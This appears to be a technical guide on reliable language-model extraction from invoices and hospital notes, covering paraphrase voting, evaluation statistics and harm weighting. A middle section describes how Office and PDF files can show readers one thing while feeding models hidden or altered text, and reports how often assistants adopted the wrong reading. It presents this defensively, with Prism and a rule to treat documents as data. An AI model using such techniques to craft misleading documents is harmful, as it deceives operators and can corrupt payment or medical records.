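The set of permitted alterations also has to be defined. Maloyan defines it by a distance $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$:

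$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

The distance could be the number of characters that differ, but this works poorly for paraphrases. Changing one character turns $4,800 into $8,800, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. A distance based on meaning would be closer to what the operator wants, but someone would have to show that it separates faithful rewrites from false ones. Maloyan describes choosing a suitable distance as an unsolved problem.

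Even a well-defined set may be too large to test in full. If an invoice has 20 words that could each be replaced by one synonym, there are 1,048,576 versions. Suppose the operator tests 300 random versions and the answer never changes. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of all versions change it, but that could still be about 10,000 versions, and a hostile author needs only one. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports no reliable shift in four models' decisions across 262 paraphrased questions, but acknowledges that other rewording might have an effect.

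The guarantee is more practical for small sets, such as eight ways of writing a date, where a program can run every combination. Maloyan also proves that if the first step of a fixed process gives the same output for every permitted alteration, the final result can't change, so no vote is needed. For example, ordinary code that standardises spacing before a deterministic extractor reads the text removes any effect of spacing. With an unconstrained paraphraser, the result can still change, because two versions of an invoice can lead to two different paraphrases.

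A false price changes a document's meaning, so it doesn't belong to any set of changes that preserve meaning. Maloyan also excludes planted instructions from a related limit on how often attacks can succeed, because they are more than small changes to the input.

### When the model and the reader see different text

Software usually converts a Word, Excel or PDF file into plain text before a language model reads it. The conversion can lose or change information that a person sees on the page. In an example from Li, a spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it in thousands, as $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors Li tested returned the stored number.

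Every rewrite made from that text also contains the wrong total. Searching the text for a supporting quotation doesn't expose the error, because 1,000,000 appears in it. The check has to use the page as a person sees it.

Across ten widely used extractors, Li found 31 places in Office files where the text given to the model could differ from the visible document. In 19 of them, at least one extractor included text that readers can't see, and in the other 12, at least one left out visible text, such as a footer with a safety limit.

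Li then tested five misleading documents on four chat assistants and four coding agents, in the versions available in October 2026. None of the documents contained instructions to the model. Each system processed each document ten times, and the systems adopted the wrong reading in 64% of the 400 trials. Every system was wrong all ten times on at least one document.

The software that read the file affected the error rate more than the model did. Claude's chat assistant was wrong in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. Google's Gemini assistant was wrong in 100% and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. Both coding agents usually inspected the parts of the file directly instead of relying on standard text extraction.

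In a separate experiment, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the documents. All three models answered wrongly every time with the faulty text and correctly every time with text from a clean version. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, and the sum matched because the extractor had ignored the display setting for those items too.

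When given the same request ten times, most chat assistants gave the wrong reading of a document either all ten times or never. Repeating the request therefore rarely exposed the error, and unanimous answers from resampling are no evidence that the assistant read the document correctly.

The same differences occur in files that nobody designed to mislead. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found that 7% of the spreadsheets displayed at least one value materially different from the stored one. Footers, which some extractors drop, appeared in 56% of the Word documents. So an operator with no reason to fear hostile suppliers could still get wrong records.

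The text extracted from a PDF can also differ from the visible page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways this can happen. They tested seven commercial services, and each was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. Reading an image of the page is the strongest defence, provided the service does it for every document. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 on documents of up to 80 pages but was vulnerable to 21 at 120 pages, and it did not warn the user of the change.

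### Reading the original file independently

Li's defence, Prism, uses the published rules of the file format to work out what a person would see. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the rules don't determine the layout, two separate programs draw the page, a vision model reads both images, and Prism flags any disagreement. This step takes about 12 seconds. The two programs may share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

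Prism recovered the correct text from 28 further misleading documents. When used only to check another extractor, it flagged 5 of 193 ordinary documents. The fast method does not yet handle slides or text in spreadsheet charts, and nearly all presentations need the slow method.

An operator without such a tool can run the extraction once on the converted text and once on images of the pages. Both readings must start from the original file. If they disagree on an important field, the record should go to a person. The page reading should not count as one more vote, because five rewrites of a faulty text would outvote it. Li estimates that reading page images costs about a hundred times as much as extracting text, so an operator might reserve it for large payments, changed bank details and a random sample of the rest.

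The prompts for both the rewriter and the extractor should mark the document as data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. Neither model needs access to email, payments or other tools. Without that access, a model that follows a planted instruction can corrupt a record but can't send an email or make a payment.

Detecting a false price requires evidence from outside the invoice. A program can compare the amount with the purchase order and the bank details with those already on file for the supplier. If the bank details have changed, someone should call the supplier on a number from the customer's own records, not the one on the invoice.

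## Testing the method on your own documents

Few of the published trials involved extraction, so they can't show whether voting over paraphrases would improve extraction from a particular hospital's records or firm's invoices. A team can find out by running a trial on its own labelled documents. The trial is worth the effort only if a brittleness test has already shown that rewording the documents changes the extracted facts.

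### Four systems on the same documents

The trial compares four systems. In this example, the team rewords the source text and votes over five views:

| System | Work for each document | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Extract once from the original | 1 |
| Resampling | Extract seven times from the original and vote | 7 |
| Voting over rewrites | Write four rewrites in one call, check them in another, extract from all five views and vote | 7 |
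| Stronger model | Extract once with a more capable model | 1 |

Resampling gets seven extractions because paraphrasing also costs money for the rewriting and checking calls. If the team rewords only the instruction, it pays for rewriting once, so both methods get the same number of extractions.

The team should log tokens and money as well as calls, because long rewrites are expensive. How the budget is set can also change the result. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several methods with repeated sampling at equal token counts, and a different limit moved one method from 2.4 points behind to 2.7 points ahead.

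All four systems need the same field definitions, output checks and rules for matching answers. The single call should use the team's best prompt and the temperature the team would use in production. In one of five comparisons in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, always taking the most probable word was 5.7 points more accurate than sampling one answer, so a single call at a high temperature could be an unfairly weak baseline.

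The test includes a stronger model because a gain over a weak system can be misleading. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, letting a larger model overrule a smaller model's vote raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 14 points, but only to about what the larger model achieved alone.

### Labelling and splitting the documents

Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, turned 300,720 hospital discharge summaries into tables and had three doctors check a sample. They stopped changing the extraction system before the final check. The doctors then reviewed 171 cases for each section that involved a language model, with two doctors independently reviewing 50 of them. The sample size comes from a standard formula:

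$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here $p$ is the expected accuracy, assumed to be 80%, and $m$ is the margin of error, 6 percentage points. Measured accuracy was between 92.2% and 99.8%, depending on the section.

A sample of that size is enough to measure one system's accuracy but too small to detect a difference of one or two points between systems. The doctors could also see the extracted values, whereas the reference records for a comparison should be made from the documents alone.

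The team then divides the documents into a development set and a test set. It uses the development set to choose the number of views and the threshold, fixes both, and runs the test set once. Three numbers of views and four thresholds make 12 versions, and the best score among them on any set of documents is probably partly due to luck. Invoices from one supplier, or notes about one patient, should go into the same set.

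Storing every extracted value lets the team calculate the result for three or five views without new model calls. Scores alone are usually not enough to choose the number of views, as Gui and colleagues found when they compared 9 votes with 17.

### Corrections and new errors

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a rescue, and a change from right to wrong a regression. The study covers methods that overrule a vote, but the same count works when a vote overrules a single call. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ fields, the change in accuracy is

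$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

Two systems with similar gains can differ in how many right answers they spoil. In one test, the model wrote eight programs to solve each problem, and the programs' answer replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed. Requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 right ones per 100 cases. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and spoiled none.

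Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 fields and gets these results:

| | Vote right | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single call right | 868 | 22 |
| Single call wrong | 40 | 70 |

The vote corrects 40 fields and spoils 22, so accuracy rises from 89.0% to 90.8%, a net gain of 1.8 points. McNemar's test checks whether such a gain could easily be due to chance. It uses only the fields on which one system is right and the other wrong:

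$$\chi^2 = \frac{(R-D)^2}{R+D} = \frac{(40-22)^2}{62} = 5.23$$

If the vote were equally likely to correct a field or spoil one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

Some software applies a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. Here it gives a statistic of 4.66 and a p-value of 0.03. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the correction. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and at most 100 pairs each, the corrected test gave a false alarm 1.9% of the time on average instead of the intended 5%, so it misses too many real differences. The uncorrected test averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%.

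The 95% interval for the hospital's gain runs from 0.3 to 3.3 points, so the true gain may be too small to be worth paying for. If the true gain is 1.8 points, a trial with 1,000 independent fields has only about a 63% chance of reaching significance. An 80% chance requires about 1,500 fields.

Comparing four systems in pairs takes six tests, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good systems and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.0083, and the hospital's 0.02 is above that threshold. A team that will adopt the vote only if it beats all three alternatives doesn't need a correction, because the vote has to pass every test, including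 the one against any alternative that is just as good.

### Why to resample whole documents

McNemar's test assumes that fields are independent, but fields from the same document tend to change together. One bad paraphrase of a hospital note can cause errors in the dose, frequency and start date at once.

Suppose the 1,000 fields come from 100 notes with ten fields each. The 40 corrections are in ten notes, four in each, and the 22 new errors are in 11 other notes, two in each. The gain is still 1.8 points, but only 21 notes provide evidence about it. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares people's answers with those of relatives, uses a version of McNemar's test for this situation. When every note has the same number of fields, it becomes

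$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2} = \frac{18^2}{10 \times 4^2 + 11 \times 2^2} = 1.59$$

where $d_k$ is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors in note $k$. The p-value is now about 0.21, so the evidence for a gain is weak.

Resampling whole documents, known as a cluster bootstrap, is more flexible because it also works for F1 and for harm scores:

1. Draw 100 notes at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some notes will appear more than once and others not at all.
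2. Keep all the fields of each drawn note together, with the results of all four systems.
3. Calculate the gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

For the hospital, this range would run from about −1.0 to 4.6 points.

Resampling whole documents can give a much wider interval than treating every extracted item as independent. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) tested ways of finding 2,338 web addresses in 200 papers. The best single format found 81% of them, with an interval of 75% to 85% from resampling papers. Treating every address as independent would have given an interval of roughly 79% to 83%.

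Other tasks show smaller effects. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for groups made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large on three benchmarks. Grouping may affect comparisons between two systems less, because both process the same difficult documents. But in the hospital's case, a 17% larger standard error would be enough to make the result insignificant.

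Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for McNemar's test, resampling by group, the Holm correction and planning the sample size.

### Stopping early

If the system uses up to five views and keeps the majority answer, it can stop once three views agree, because the other two can't change the winner. Suppose each view gives the model's usual answer with probability 0.9, independently, and there is only one alternative:

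| Calls needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73.0% |
| 4 | 22.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

The average is 3.3 calls, about a third fewer than five. The team can check this reduction on its own data by replaying the stored answers in order.

Early stopping saves less when one call extracts a whole record, because the system has to continue until every field is settled. With four such fields that vary independently, the average rises to 3.9 calls, and with ten to 4.3. Early stopping also saves nothing on rewrites the system has already produced.

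Stopping early can save more calls when the vote is larger. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five reasoning benchmarks, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote. Its stopping rule also used the model's confidence.

Three matching answers decide a vote among five views, but they are weak evidence of what the model would usually answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a stopping rule that identifies the model's most common answer with 95% confidence. The rule needs at least 53 unanimous samples, and the answer it identifies may still be wrong. A team that stops early also can't tell whether the five views would have split three to two or agreed unanimously, so a team that uses agreement to select records for review may prefer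 to run all five.

### Weighing errors by harm

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests document-reading software and penalises errors by severity, because a wrong dose can injure a patient while a misspelt name may delay a clerk by a minute. A wrong value in a form is critical and must lower a page's score by at least ten points out of 100, however long the page is. A typo that preserves the meaning is minor, and a harmless change of format carries no penalty. The test records errors separately from penalties, so users can apply their own penalties without running the software again.

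The hospital can do the same, provided it sets the weights before it sees the results. Suppose a wrong dose counts as ten units of harm and a misspelt name as one, and the 62 changed fields are these:

| Field | Corrected | Spoiled | Harm per error | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 4 | 9 | 10 | +50 |
| Name | 36 | 13 | 1 | −23 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | | +27 |

The vote makes the database more accurate overall but also more dangerous, because it removes misspelt names while adding wrong doses. The exact weights matter little here, since the vote increases total harm whenever a wrong dose counts for more than 4.6 misspelt names.

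The same calculation should include fields that the system sends to a person for review. The reviewer's time costs money, but a wrong value does no further harm once the reviewer corrects it.

Serious errors are usually rare, so a small trial reveals little about them. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* graded errors in AI-written clinical notes as no harm, low harm, or moderate to fatal harm. Across five cases, one model made one error in the most harmful group and another made none. If doses matter most, the hospital should include extra notes with dose changes and report the results on those notes separately, so that they don't distort the overall accuracy.

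### Deciding from the results

In the example, the obvious remedy is to vote on names and take doses from the single call. That would correct 36 fields and make 13 correct ones wrong. It would also save more than early stopping, since skipping a vote avoids all of its extra calls, as *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out. But the saving is small if the same call extracts both names and doses.

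The hospital should choose such fields on the development documents and confirm the choice on the test documents. Otherwise it will tend to pick fields where voting helped by chance. Results for a single field can be very uncertain. In *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), a small model extracting medical decisions from discharge summaries found 13% of the treatment goals, but there were only 46 of them, and the interval from resampling documents ran from 3% to 47%.

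Before the test, the team should also set the smallest gain that would justify the cost. If the interval includes both zero and that gain, the trial is inconclusive, and the team can label more documents or keep the single call. The team should adopt the method only if the trial produces every result in the second column below. Any result in the last column is a reason to reject it.

| Result to check | Adopt for all fields | Use on selected fields only | Reject |
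|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over one call, resampling whole documents | The whole interval is above the smallest worthwhile gain | The same, but only for fields chosen in advance | The whole interval is below the smallest worthwhile gain |
| Comparison with resampling at equal calls | The vote is more accurate | The vote is more accurate on those fields | Resampling is at least as accurate |
| Comparison with the stronger model | The vote does less harm, or the same harm for less money | The same, for those fields | The stronger model does no more harm and costs no more |
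| Critical fields, such as doses | Corrections outnumber new errors | New errors are frequent, but the system can leave these fields out of the vote | New errors are frequent, and the system can't leave these fields out |
| Total harm, including reviewers' time | Lower | Lower when the vote covers only those fields | No lower for any set of fields chosen in advance |
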